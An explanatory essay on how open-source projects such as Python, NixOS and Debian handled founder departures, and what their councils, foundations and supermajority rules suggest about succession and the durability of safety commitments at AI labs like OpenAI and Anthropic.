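# Open-source founder departures and what they teach about succession and control at AI labs

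## What a founder controls, and what a handover has to pass on

Open-source software, which includes programming languages, web servers and operating systems, can be read, copied, changed and passed on by anyone. Much of it started with one person who decided for years what went into it. When the founder retires, loses interest or falls out with the other developers, the project needs another way to make those decisions, and its users find out whether its promises depended on the founder.

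Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI developers or AI labs, have a similar problem. Founders still lead several of them, and a later leader could drop the public promises the companies have made about safety. Open-source projects have changed leaders many more times, mostly in public, so they offer useful evidence for the labs, though the two kinds of organisation promise rather different things.

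### How an open-source project works

A project keeps its code in a repository, a store of files that records every change and who made it. The licence makes the project open source. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), from the Open Source Initiative, requires a licence to let people modify the software and distribute the result on the same terms, without excluding any person, group or field of work.

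Anyone can propose a change, usually by copying the repository, editing the copy and asking the project to include the edit. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes and publish releases, then accepts or declines it. Projects use the word loosely, and Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* notes that in some of them the maintainers are simply the people named on the front page. The stricter sense matters for succession because it identifies who can accept changes and publish releases.

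A founder often keeps the final say over a project's maintainers. Open-source developers call this founder-leader the "benevolent dictator for life", or BDFL. The title exaggerates how much the person decides day to day. According to Producing OSS's *Benevolent Dictators*, part of a handbook for people who run open-source projects, successful founder-leaders let the group settle most questions through discussion, defer to whoever knows the area best, and step in only when the group is stuck and wants a decision.

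Few projects write any of this down. A developer who holds the position in some projects says in *BDFL* that the power is often only implied. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects for files with "governance" in the name. It found them in 72 projects (0.9 percent), and only 54 of those had any content to analyse. The search would have missed rules on a separate website or under another file name, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be many times higher for written rules to be common.

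*Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) points out that projects on open-source hosting sites start with a single founding contributor by design, and that most never leave that arrangement. *Implicit feudalism* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021) uses its title phrase to describe online communities generally, where the software nudges people to accept nearly all-powerful administrators. A founder can therefore hold complete power that nobody granted, with no rule for passing it on.

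The main restraint on that power is the fork, an independent copy of the project that other people develop under other rules. Producing OSS's *Social and Political Infrastructure* compares the founder-leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory and move there. Such a ruler compromises early, which is why the handbook finds "no true dictators" in free software and why forks are rare. The handbook also calls control of the main repository "irrelevant", since developers can always move to another copy. That seems too strong, at least for a handover.

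### The four things that have to change hands

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In their theory, effective control depends on who has the information, but in a software project it depends at least as much on who has the passwords. Formal control is the right to decide, as set out in a constitution, charter, contract or law. Operating control is the practical power to act through accounts, servers and signing keys (the secret codes that prove a release is genuine).

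A founder can hand over formal control of a project without handing over the practical means to release it. Suppose a developer named Ruth writes a small library that unpacks compressed files, and thousands of other programs come to depend on it. After ten years she has had enough, so she publishes a charter that gives every decision to a council of three, elected by the contributors. A month later somebody finds a flaw that lets a malicious file take over a computer. The council writes a fix and votes to release it the same day. But other programs fetch the library from a public package index, where only Ruth's account can publish it, and logging in requires a code sent to her phone. Ruth is on a boat and can't be reached, so the council can't ship the fix despite having full formal control.

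The council could copy the code and publish it under a new name, which is the handbook's remedy. But every program that fetches the old name would keep fetching the flawed version until its developers noticed and switched. Control of the publishing account decides what users install this week, even though control of the repository may well be irrelevant to who writes the code next year. Ruth, or a thief with her password and phone, could also use the account to publish a version that the council had rejected.

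The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) awards badges to projects that follow good practice. To earn a silver badge under its *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)*, a project must be able to accept changes and publish releases within a week of confirming that it has lost any one person. Somebody else needs the "keys, passwords, and legal rights" to do this. Ruth's library would not meet the requirement. For people who run a project alone, OpenSSF suggests a lockbox and a will.

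The people are the third thing to pass on. Somebody has to know the code well enough to change it safely, want to do the work, and accept the new leadership. Producing OSS calls the likelihood that a project would continue if all its founding members left its "survivability". This is hard to raise quickly because the people who remain are often already overloaded. Oliveira and colleagues found that governance files give maintainers a combination of technical, managerial and community duties, so losing one person can leave several jobs unfilled. If one company pays most of the developers, it will also influence what they do after the founder leaves, regardless of the charter.

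The fourth is the purpose, meaning what the project is for and what it has promised its users. Writing the purpose into a charter does not necessarily protect it. Crossplane, one of the projects in Oliveira and colleagues' sample, has a steering committee whose job is to "own the overall charter, vision, and direction", so the committee can rewrite the purpose as well as guard it. Some organisations therefore use an entrenched commitment, a promise that the ordinary decision-makers cannot change without a larger majority or another body's consent.

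### Council, foundation or fork

Open-source projects have mostly taken one of three routes out of founder leadership, sometimes in combination.

A steering council is a small group, usually elected by the contributors, that takes over the founder-leader's final say. Foster (2026), in *Open Source Governance Practices*, says many mature projects move to an elected committee once a single group of maintainers can no longer decide everything. She advises projects to write their rules early, while things are going well, and to include a way to remove people, even from the top position. Python's founder resigned in 2018 without naming a successor. *Is BDFL a death sentence?*, published days later, cites the programmer Eric Raymond's rule that a developer who loses interest in a program owes it a competent successor, and adds that letting the community choose is arguably just as good. An election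 transfers only formal control, so somebody still has to hand over the accounts.

A foundation is a non-profit body that holds a project's money, name or other assets. Foster says that projects typically transfer their trademarks, repositories and websites to it. This route deals most directly with operating control, but she warns that it is close to irreversible because a project is unlikely to get its assets back. She also cautions that most foundations look after many projects and that joining one does not by itself bring in new contributors, so the project still has to find them.

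Developers who fork a project take the code and their own understanding of its purpose, and leave nearly everything else behind. Producing OSS's *Forks* lists the assets that nobody can copy, including trademarks, money in the bank and hardware. When both sides claim to be the real project, whoever owns the trademark or controls the web domain usually settles the matter. A reader commenting on Eden's *The Peaceful Transfer of Power in Open Source Projects* wrote that code is easy to fork, but it is "nigh-impossible to fork the community, the sites, the funding".

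Most forks fail, by the handbook's account, but some do better than their founders intended. Cygnus Software, a company with many developers working on the GNU compiler GCC, disagreed with GCC's official maintainers and started a copy called EGCS. EGCS accepted improvements faster and made no claim to be the official version. Once major operating system distributors began choosing EGCS, the official maintainers gave up their own code and adopted the EGCS code under the GCC name. The maintainers had held that name throughout, but it was worth little to them once the developers and distributors had moved to EGCS.

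### Who controls an AI lab

At an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff. At an AI lab, this chain extends to the model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model) and to computing capacity (the data centres full of specialised chips needed to train a large model or serve it to many users). Formal control runs down from the shareholders, but much of the operating control lies with the staff who can access the weights and the suppliers who own the machines.

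The leading labs have changed the top of the chain of control. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company when the present arrangement took effect in October 2025, while Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent and current and former employees and other investors owned 47 percent. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, reports that a special share would let the Foundation control the board even if it sold that stake. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that assessed the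 restructuring, adds that the non-profit can halt the release of a model.

Anthropic divides the power differently. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees generally elect and remove a majority of the directors and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. This is an extreme form of supervoting share, a share whose portion of the votes is much larger than its portion of the company's value.

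These are all formal powers, and they can fail in the way Ruth's charter failed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who actually gets to say no at such a company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, the article recalls, a revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back within four days. Obligations to suppliers and creditors limit a leader's choices further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. The next leader will inherit those commitments, and one who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to find the money elsewhere.

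### What the promises are, and when one counts as kept

Open-source projects usually make three kinds of commitment. They promise to keep the code under a free licence. They also promise a certain standard of security. OpenSSF's badge criteria, for instance, require a first response to any vulnerability report within 14 days, and its *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) sets further controls on who has access and how the project builds its releases. Many projects also promise independence, so that no single company can run the project for its own benefit.

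A safety commitment at an AI lab is a published promise about when the company will test, restrict, delay or withhold a model. It most resembles the security promise in open source, since both require developers to do extra work now to prevent later harm, often to people who had no say. It differs from the licence promise in that an open-source licence cannot bar any field of use, while a lab may promise to bar some, for example by refusing to help with weapons.

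A leader's broken promise is also easier to remedy in an open-source project than at an AI lab. A new leader can put future versions of a program under a restrictive licence, but people who already have a copy generally keep their rights to it and can fork it. The public has no similar remedy when a lab breaks a promise to withhold a dangerous model. Releasing the model may do irreversible harm, and further copies would add to the danger. Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a lab's broken promise. Anyone can read a licence or time the reply to a bug report, but a lab may never disclose a decision to shorten a safety test.

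Most promises are easy to keep on most days, so a commitment's survival on paper is weak evidence that it has been kept. In the cases here, a commitment therefore counts as kept if it outlasted the change of leader and the new leadership applied it when doing so meant losing money, speed or support. For an open-source project, that situation might arise when a sponsor offers to pay the developers if they accept a restrictive licence. For a lab, it might arise when a finished model fails a safety test in the week a competitor releases its own. Competition of this kind already affects what labs will promise. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not pace frontier development by itself and wants most such measures to apply across the industry.

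A test that the founder passed before leaving is evidence about the founder, but only weak evidence about the arrangement that followed. The standard can also miss a very strong rule, which may face few difficult tests or none because it discourages challenges, much as the possibility of a fork keeps founder-leaders in check. Where no test has occurred, it is fair to call the commitment "untested".

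## Python and NixOS: an elected council takes over from the founder

Guido van Rossum created Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, in 1989 and led it until July 2018, when he gave up the final say. He left no successor and no procedure for choosing one. Python's maintainers, called core developers, spent the rest of that year deciding how to replace him, and by February 2019 they had elected a council. NixOS, an operating system based on Linux, also moved from its founder to an elected committee in 2024, with much more trouble.

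### The resignation

Significant changes to Python go through Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs), documents that describe a change and argue for it. Van Rossum, or someone he chose, accepted or rejected each one. PEP 572 proposed the notation ":=" for storing a value in the middle of a larger expression, so that a programmer could calculate, name and test a value in one line. The convenience was modest, but *Python post-Guido* (Edge, 2018) describes enormous threads on two mailing lists, where the same ideas kept coming up, and two polls that went against the feature. Van Rossum, who had joined the proposal as a co-author, still got it accepted.

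On 12 July he wrote to the core developers, "I don't ever want to have to fight so hard for a PEP" (quoted in Selivanov, 2018, *Transfer of power*). He said he would stay on as an ordinary developer but would not appoint a successor, and he asked whether the others meant to create a democracy, an anarchy, a dictatorship or a federation. He was not worried about everyday decisions, because people rarely asked him about those, but he thought the group needed new procedures for deciding on PEPs and admitting new core developers.

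In *An update on Python's governance* (2018), the core developer Brett Cannon writes that the project had lost van Rossum's consistent sense of how the language should feel and his role as the last resort in any dispute. The project had long run day to day without him. Its developers had the accounts and the skills, but nobody had the right to settle a contested change. This was the reverse of the problem in Ruth's library, where the council had the right to decide but could not publish.

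During that gap, one developer suggested putting off major language changes for a while, and some people with pending PEPs grew impatient. Decisions resumed only in 2019, after the first council made the procedural changes it announced in *Initial updates to PEP 1 for Steering Council based governance*.

### Choosing how to choose

With the founder gone, it was unclear who could approve a new constitution. Edge reports that several developers hoped van Rossum would pick one, but he wanted to stay out of it. He also ruled out the Python Software Foundation (PSF), the non-profit behind the language, although he was its president at the time. That left the decision to the core developers.

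Python's core developers began with the voting rules. *PEP 8001* (Cannon, Heimes and colleagues, 2018) invited all of them to vote and asked those who were inactive, and meant to remain so, to abstain, though nobody would enforce this. Python's users and the companies that depended on it had no vote. Cannon explained that the result would affect core developers most, and that inactive ones were not excluded because the group could not agree on what "active" meant.

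Developers at an in-person meeting first settled on instant-runoff voting, but some who had not been part of that decision objected. Edge (2018), in *Python gets a new governance model*, quotes Nathaniel Smith's complaint that a few people were resolving disagreements "by pure fiat" to meet a deadline they had set themselves. The group reopened the question and chose a Condorcet method, in which each voter ranks all the options and the winner is the one that would beat every other option in a two-way contest. Occasionally no option wins, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The developers would then vote again on the tied options.

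The ballot was secret, and the organisers published the votes without names. Voters could rank "Further discussion" above any proposal they thought was worse than no decision. Fewer than a hundred people were eligible to vote, but a careful procedure mattered because the developers had no higher authority to appeal to if the losers rejected the result.

Seven proposals reached the ballot. Smith and Donald Stufft submitted PEP 8016 in early November, after reading the others and deciding that an option was missing. In *Working discussion for PEP 8016*, they worried that some rival plans lacked crucial details and would force everyone through the same poorly defined process again. According to *Python governance vote (December 2018)*, the official count, 62 of the 94 eligible developers voted, and PEP 8016 beat every other option head to head.

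| Option | Who would have had the final say | Votes for PEP 8016 against this option |
|---|---|---|
| PEP 8012 | No central authority | 40 to 22 |
| PEP 8011 | Three equal leaders | 37 to 20 |
| PEP 8015 | A committee of five that decides how to take decisions, without taking them | 41 to 18 |
| PEP 8014 | The community, with as little procedure as possible | 50 to 9 |
| PEP 8010 | One technical leader | 44 to 15 |
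| PEP 8013 | A council from outside the core developers | 55 to 6 |
| Further discussion | Nobody yet | 57 to 4 |

Cannon guessed that PEP 8016 won because it was most people's second or third choice. The published ballots mostly support him. Twenty of the 62 voters ranked it first, alone or tied, and another 28 ranked it second or third. A proposal that few voters disliked was probably a better start for a new authority than one with keener supporters and more opponents. The voters showed little interest in another single leader.

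### The rules, and what they guard against

Smith and Stufft (2018) wanted their proposal, *PEP 8016*, to be boring. They wrote that they were not experts in governance, and they took most of the details from Django, a Python project for building websites that already had a council. The core developers turned the proposal into the project's constitution, *PEP 13* (2018), which they have amended only lightly since.

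The core team elects a new five-member council after each feature release. Members have no term limits, but regular elections stop a leader from staying on simply because nobody has raised the matter, and they give a tired member a respectable time to leave. If a member is out of contact for a month, the others can vote to replace that person, so one disappearance cannot stop the council from working.

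No more than two council members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the lowest-ranked of the three loses the seat to the next candidate. If a job change or a takeover breaks the limit mid-term, someone has to resign. The core developer Łukasz Langa raised the concern behind this rule within days of van Rossum's resignation, when he pointed out that a company could control a three-person council by employing two of its members. With five seats and a limit of two, a company's employees cannot form a majority of the full council, though they could still carry a vote if two of the other three members abstained. The limit applies only to the council, so a company that employed much of the core team would also employ much of the electorate.

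The council can accept or reject PEPs, enforce or update the code of conduct, work with the PSF on the project's assets, and delegate any of these powers. It cannot change PEP 13, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast by the core team in a ballot that should stay open for two weeks. Without this limit, a council could lengthen its own term or abolish elections.

A council might also try to keep power by choosing who can vote. New core developers need a two-thirds vote of the existing ones, so the council cannot add its own supporters to the electorate by itself, though it can veto a newcomer. Edge notes that the text does not specify the veto well. Smith defended it by saying he hoped nobody would ever need it. The council can expel a core developer by a two-thirds majority, which means at least four votes when all five members vote, and it cannot delegate this power.

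The core team can remove council members before the next election through a vote of no confidence. One core developer must call for the vote in public, and a second must support the call within a week. Two-thirds of those voting can then remove a single member or the whole council. The high threshold protects a council that has only made an unpopular decision, which matters in a project whose founder left after making one. The council may not expel anyone during the vote, so it can't remove its critics before they finish voting.

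The council is also instructed to use these powers as little as possible. It should prefer seeking consensus to voting, and setting up a standard process to ruling on individual cases. Nobody can enforce this instruction as they could a two-thirds vote requirement, but it guards against the five members taking on the founder's role and being drawn into every argument and worn out, as van Rossum was.

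PEP 13 mostly protects the procedure for making decisions, with much less protection for the project's purpose. The council's mandate is to maintain the quality and stability of the language and keep contribution accessible, but the text contains no promise about the licence and requires no special majority to abandon a stated value. The Debian project's constitution does entrench promises of that kind.

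### The council at work

Van Rossum was one of 17 candidates in the first council election, in early 2019. Smith and Durbin (2019), in *PEP 8100*, record that 69 of 96 eligible developers voted and that he came first with 45 votes, one more than Cannon. At a conference that spring, he compared giving up the language to sending a child to college. He said he had nominated himself because "you never stop worrying." Edge (2019), in *A panel with the new Python steering council*, also reports that he was relieved that five people now shared the stress of settling every controversy. He expected the community to trust the council because the community had elected it.

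His presence on the council makes the first year weak evidence about the new rules. Developers who accepted a decision in 2019 may have been accepting the council's authority or deferring to the founder, as they always had. The next election, in December 2019, removed this ambiguity because van Rossum was not among the five winners listed in *PEP 8101*. Turnout was 63 of 82, slightly higher than in the previous election.

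The vote had settled who would run the project, but Cannon warned at the time that it had not settled who would guide the design of the language. The council handled this by giving most PEPs to a delegate with the right expertise. Barry Warsaw, a member of the first council, said that van Rossum had delegated more or less as a last resort, while the council did so as a first resort. In delegating, the council was following the instruction about restraint, at least at the start. But the language may lose some of the consistency that came from one person's taste, which was Cannon's objection in 2018 to deciding features by a vote.

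After seven years, the arrangement still works and its rules have barely changed. The amendments recorded in PEP 13 concern voting methods, time limits and ties. Python has also copied the model for a new Packaging Council. *Announcing the Packaging Council Election Candidates for 2026!* (Gedam, 2026) lists 17 nominees for its five seats. After the first cycle, members will serve staggered two-year terms, so a single election can replace only about half of them, whereas all five steering council seats come up together.

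Fewer people run for the steering council than before. hugovk (2025), in *Steering Council election*, counted six candidates for five seats in 2025, against eight to ten in most earlier years. An election that only one candidate can lose does little to discipline incumbents. The list of eligible voters also has to be kept current. Before the same vote, *Voting Eligibility for upcoming Steering Council Election (2026 Term)* reported that 28 core developers had been notified that they were due to be marked inactive and would then lose their votes.

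### A grant the foundation turned down

The best-documented case of Python giving up money for a commitment was a decision by the Python Software Foundation (PSF), not the steering council. The PSF has its own board and holds its own elections (Python Software Foundation, *PSF board election dates for 2026*, 2026).

In January 2025 the PSF applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government research funder, for $1.5 million to improve security. Help Net Security's *Python Foundation rejects US government grant earmarked for security improvements* describes a plan to build tools that would check every package uploaded to PyPI, the public index from which programmers fetch Python libraries. Existing checks began only after someone found a problem. The NSF recommended the project for funding and then sent its conditions.

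The PSF would have had to affirm that it did not, and would not during the grant, "operate any programs that advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) "or discriminatory equity ideology" in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The condition covered all the foundation's work, including work the grant did not fund, and the NSF could reclaim money already spent if it found a breach. The foundation's statement, which Pam (2025) reposted in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal to US government grant*, quotes its mission to support "a diverse and international community of Python programmers". In October 2025 the board voted unanimously to withdraw the proposal.

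The grant was worth more than a quarter of the PSF's annual budget, which Willison (2025), a board member writing under the same title, put at less than $6 million. The share of each year's budget would have been smaller if the NSF had paid it over several years. TechRadar's *Python rejects $1.5m US government grant to avoid compromising ethics* reports that it would have been the largest grant the foundation had ever received.

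Some readers thought the board had misread the condition. In *PSF probably would've been OK*, fest3er (2025) pointed to its closing words about violating federal law and argued that the PSF's ordinary activities would have been safe. That may be legally right, but the foundation would have spent the money before finding out, and Willison called the possible repayment an existential risk. The NSF had not singled out the PSF. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity* dates the condition to a general change in the agency's grant terms in May 2025, and The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches coding to researchers, had already refused money for the same reason.

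The vote is harder to interpret because a board that cared nothing for the mission might also have refused money that the government could take back. Still, the board publicly gave the mission as a reason and accepted a real loss, which is fairly good evidence that the commitment affected its decision. Keeping that commitment also meant giving up work on security, another of the project's commitments. Part of that loss was temporary. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* that Anthropic agreed in January 2026 to give the PSF the same sum over two years, with an emphasis on security.

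This case is evidence about a foundation with a written mission and a board willing to apply it. It does not test the steering council, because the council's members did not vote on the grant and PEP 13's limits on employers and expulsions did not affect the outcome.

### NixOS: a founder under pressure

NixOS grew out of Nix, a tool for installing software that Eelco Dolstra began developing in 2003 while he was a researcher in the Netherlands. Unlike Van Rossum, whose departure surprised his colleagues, Dolstra left after some of his colleagues demanded it.

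In April 2024 a group of contributors published an open letter asking Dolstra to resign from the board of the NixOS Foundation. Their complaints included the sponsorship of Nix conferences by Anduril, an American weapons company, and his position at Determinate Systems, which he had co-founded to sell Nix products. They also believed that he held an informal veto, which left moderators and other volunteers unsure whether their decisions would stand. He rejected this account and described himself as one of several developers, with little say over most of the project. When a founder's powers are not written down, people can disagree about whether they exist.

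By the end of that month, the board had announced that he would step down and an assembly would draft a constitution. Contributors elected a seven-member steering committee in the autumn. By then, some of the discontented were working on forks, including Lix, a copy of the Nix tool.

The committee had been in office for less than a year when members of the moderation team resigned in September 2025, accusing it of interfering in their work. Both sides have a reasonable case. Moderators cannot apply rules evenly if they have to satisfy committee members in every dispute, and people will learn to appeal to whichever member likes them. But moderators can exclude people from a project, and if the elected committee may not question them, nobody the contributors elected is responsible for that power.

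An election therefore did not settle who had authority at NixOS, probably in part because of how the founder left. Van Rossum resigned by choice, took no part in deciding what came next, and then stood for election under rules others had written. Nobody had defeated him, so his admirers had no reason to resent the new council. The NixOS constitution came out of a conflict, and people who had disagreed about Dolstra went on to disagree about the committee.

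The disputes also differed in subject. Python's developers disagreed about a piece of notation, and once PEP 572 was in the language there was little left to argue about. NixOS contributors disagreed about which sponsors to accept and whom to exclude, and each new incident could restart the argument. PEP 13 does at least assign this kind of power in advance, by giving the council authority over the code of conduct and requiring a two-thirds majority for an expulsion. Such a rule establishes who decides, but it cannot make people accept the decision if they already distrust those who make it.

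## Debian: founding promises that take a three-to-one vote to change

Debian is a free operating system maintained by volunteers around the world. Ian Murdock started it in 1993 and left in 1996. The remaining members wrote down the project's promises to its users and later made them much harder to change than ordinary decisions. Python's constitution protects only its own rules in this way.

### From the founder to yearly elections

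In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, O'Mahony and Ferraro (2007) studied Debian's leadership over the project's first 13 years. They drew on 48 interviews, 17,317 mailing-list messages and the platforms of 34 candidates for leader. They sorted the platforms by how much power each candidate wanted the leader to have.

Murdock had listened to contributors but kept the final say, and he chose his successor, Bruce Perens, on his own. Perens began calling himself president and started several schemes to help Debian cope with its growth. The developers objected, since nobody had agreed that a leader had such powers. Perens found the position awkward too, and proposed an elected board. According to Debian's *Board of Directors elected* (1997), the board's first task was to draft a charter. Some months later, a group of developers persuaded Perens not to stand for project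 leader. Ian Jackson took over in January 1998. Debian (1998) announced that Perens would stay on as president of Software in the Public Interest, the non-profit that held the project's money.

Debian's main promises are in two texts from 1997, when Perens led the project. In the Social Contract, Debian promises to remain free, keep its bug database public, and put users and free software first. The Debian Free Software Guidelines define which licences count as free, and the Open Source Initiative later adapted them into its Open Source Definition. Debian's founder had already left, and Perens followed within months, so the promises never had the backing of a long-serving founder-leader.

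Jackson led the drafting of a constitution, which the members approved in December 1998. O'Mahony and Ferraro write that 357 developers ratified it, but *Ratifying the constitution* (1998) gives 357 as the total number of maintainers. Debian (1998) counted 86 valid votes, nearly all in favour. The constitution gave the leader a one-year term. Wichert Akkerman won the first election, beating three other candidates (Webster, *Debian Elects A New Leader*, 1999).

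In O'Mahony and Ferraro's account, the developers accepted a leader's authority once they had limited it. The leader should follow the consensus and has no more say over the code than anyone else. A separate committee settles technical disputes, and the members can recall the leader. Many developers said they wanted a hands-off leader, but no candidate who offered to be one won an election between 1999 and 2006. In 2006, some members called a vote to remove the leader and lost. Perens's critics had no such procedure earlier, so they had to persuade him to leave.

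The study also found that, among 815 developers, members of the 2003 leadership team had met an average of 43 other developers in person, compared with about nine for the rest. But the data included only about eight team members, and some may have met so many colleagues because they already held important jobs. The interviews and election records are better evidence of how Debian members came to accept the office.

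### How the three-to-one rule works

Debian's 1998 constitution required a three-to-one majority to amend it but had no rule for changing the Social Contract. When some members tried to change the contract in 2000, they ended up arguing about procedure. *The constitution and the social contract* (2000) proposed giving the contract the same standing as the constitution. In October 2003 the members named the Social Contract and the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) as "foundation documents", which only a three-to-one majority can replace. Slashdot's *Debian Can Now Amend Social Contract, DFSG* presented this as a new permission to amend the documents, which was correct, but the rule also set a high barrier to amending them.

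The constitution lists the foundation documents, so a smaller majority cannot avoid the three-to-one rule by removing a document from the list. Debian protects these documents by requiring a larger majority of its ordinary voters, whereas Anthropic's charter relies on another body's consent.

The voters are Debian's developers, about a thousand volunteers whom the leader's delegates have admitted. Users have no vote. Under the current constitution, which Debian (2022) adopted that March, a decision by the whole membership, called a general resolution, works as follows:

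1. A developer proposes a text and five others sponsor it. The leader and the technical committee need no sponsors.
2. The members discuss it for two to three weeks. Anyone with five sponsors can add a rival option to the ballot.
3. Each voter ranks the options over a further two weeks. Every ballot includes "None of the above".
4. The project secretary drops any option that too few people rank above "None of the above". With 1,000 developers, an option needs 48 such votes.
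5. The secretary also drops any option with more opponents than supporters, counting as supporters those who rank it above "None of the above" and as opponents those who rank it below. An option that changes a foundation document needs at least three supporters for every opponent.
6. The remaining options compete in pairs by simple majority, under a Condorcet method like the one Python's developers chose.

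Suppose 400 developers vote on two options. Option A amends the Social Contract, while option B issues an ordinary policy statement. A has 280 supporters and 100 opponents, and 20 voters rank it level with "None of the above". Although 70 percent of voters support A, the secretary drops it because 280 is less than three times 100. B needs only a simple majority and wins with 230 supporters and 150 opponents, even though voters prefer A to B by 250 to 130. If five of A's opponents had supported it instead, A would have had exactly three supporters for each opponent (285 to 95) and would have beaten B.

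The three-to-one threshold applies only when an amendment is compared with "None of the above". If two amendments both meet it, a margin of one vote can decide between them.

### The "editorial" change of 2004

In January 2004 the developer Andrew Suffield proposed new wording for the Social Contract. He wrote in *GR* (2004) that it "corrects various linguistic errors" and better reflects the original intent. Debian had promised to remain free software, and the new wording promised that "the Debian system and all its components" would be free, which covered manuals, fonts and firmware (the small programs that run inside devices such as wireless cards).

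Debian's *General Resolution* (2004) on these amendments records 174 votes in favour and 39 against, well above three to one. Few people had been paying attention, and a developer signing as Stephen (2004) pointed out that 214 members had voted, compared with 482 in that year's leadership election. Debian's *General Resolution* (2004) on a separate collection of non-free programs shows that 459 members had taken a side a month earlier, when Suffield proposed that Debian stop distributing the collection, and that most had opposed him.

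The release manager, Anthony Towns, then applied the new wording literally. He announced that Debian would have to remove documentation and firmware before releasing the next version, code-named Sarge, and that he did not expect to release it that year, according to Slashdot's *Social Contract Amendment May Bump Sarge To 2005* (2004). A reader commenting on Köthe's *Debian postpones social contract changes* (2004) objected that an editorial change could not have forced anyone to remove anything, and that the threat came from Towns's own release policy. The promise affected the release because Towns, who had operating control over the release, was willing to enforce the promise.

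The members voted again in June. Debian's *General Resolution* (2004) on the release schedule gives these results, with each option measured against the default of making no decision:

| Option | Majority needed | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the change until 1 September | 3:1 | 293 | 78 | Lost to the winner |
| Suspend the change until Sarge is out | 3:1 | 339 | 45 | Won |
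| Keep the change and add an apology to the contract | 3:1 | 270 | 93 | Dropped |
| Repeal the change | 3:1 | 255 | 110 | Dropped |
| Adopt a guide to such transitions as a foundation document | 3:1 | 258 | 106 | Dropped |
| Never again knowingly release anything non-free | 1:1 | 155 | 188 | Dropped |

Sarge came out in June 2005, and the stricter wording took effect afterwards. Keeping the promise at once would have meant a long delay for Debian, which the members chose to avoid. But they said publicly that they were making an exemption, and they specified an event that would end it.

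In 2006 the same problem threatened the next version, Etch. A proposal for a formal firmware exception to the Guidelines won 199 votes to 111, short of the three-to-one majority it needed. Debian's *General Resolution* on the matter records that members voted 271 to 42 to release Etch despite its firmware problems, in an ordinary resolution that needed only a simple majority. A three-to-one rule therefore protects the wording of a promise much better than it protects compliance, because a simple majority can still vote to release a system that does not meet it.

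### Firmware in the installer, 2022

By 2022 many computers needed non-free firmware before Debian would work properly on them, and the official installer left it out. Steve McIntyre, a long-standing developer, started a general resolution to settle the matter. Debian's *General Resolution* (2022) on non-free firmware lists six options:

| Option | Majority needed | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
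| One installer, with firmware; contract unchanged | 1:1 | 264 | 91 | Lost to the winner |
| Both kinds of installer, recommending the one with firmware; contract unchanged | 1:1 | 291 | 63 | Lost to the winner |
| Permit installers with firmware beside the free one | 1:1 | 306 | 51 | Lost to the winner |
| Keep non-free software out of Debian's installers | 1:1 | 135 | 197 | Dropped |
| Amend the contract; one installer, with firmware | 3:1 | 289 | 63 | Won |
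| Amend the contract; keep both kinds of installer | 3:1 | 311 | 42 | Lost to the winner |

The winning option added only one sentence to the Social Contract, allowing official installation media to include firmware that some hardware requires. It beat the other amendment by 169 votes to 163 in a head-to-head count. Ian Jackson, replying to the announcement in *General Resolution* (2022), suspected that a third version would have won had it been on the ballot. That version would have amended the contract and recommended the installer with firmware while keeping the free one.

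The first and fifth options would have produced the same installer, but only the fifth also amended Debian's contract. Members preferred the fifth by 229 votes to 72, even though the first needed only a simple majority. McIntyre, who published his ballot in *Firmware again* (2022), also ranked the fifth above the first. Members had bypassed their own promise in 2006, but this time most of them wanted its text to match what they were about to do.

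The three-to-one requirement did not stop Debian's members from relaxing their promise for firmware each time it became hard to keep. But they could change the text only through a public proposal with named sponsors, weeks of discussion and a recorded count. Anyone can still look up what they changed, when, and who proposed it.

For years anyone could also look up how each member had voted. In a 2006 argument about the "editorial" change, one developer pointed a critic to the published tally, which showed that the critic had voted for it (*Amendment to GR on GFDL, and the changes to the Social Contract*, 2006). The constitution has kept individual ballots secret since March 2022, which reduced accountability somewhat, although the names of proposers and sponsors remain public. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) welcomed the secrecy because people need not fear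 how others will react to their vote.

### When the protected text is a mistake

A supermajority rule protects whatever text is in force, even text that members regret. Members adopted the stricter wording in 2004 with 174 votes. Two months later, 255 members were willing to repeal it, but 110 were opposed, so repeal fell short of the required three-to-one majority. Supporters of repeal argued that people should be able to correct their mistakes, and that the title of the first vote had been misleading.

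Steve Langasek, who had sponsored the original change, conceded part of this in the same 2006 discussion, saying that he could draw no firm conclusion about what the project as a whole wanted, given the low turnout in the first vote and the simple majority for repeal in the second. Another developer replied, in an exchange quoted by Marant (2006), that people who do not vote do not care. That is a poor answer, because the proposer had described the change as a correction of language, and members who trusted that description had little reason to vote.

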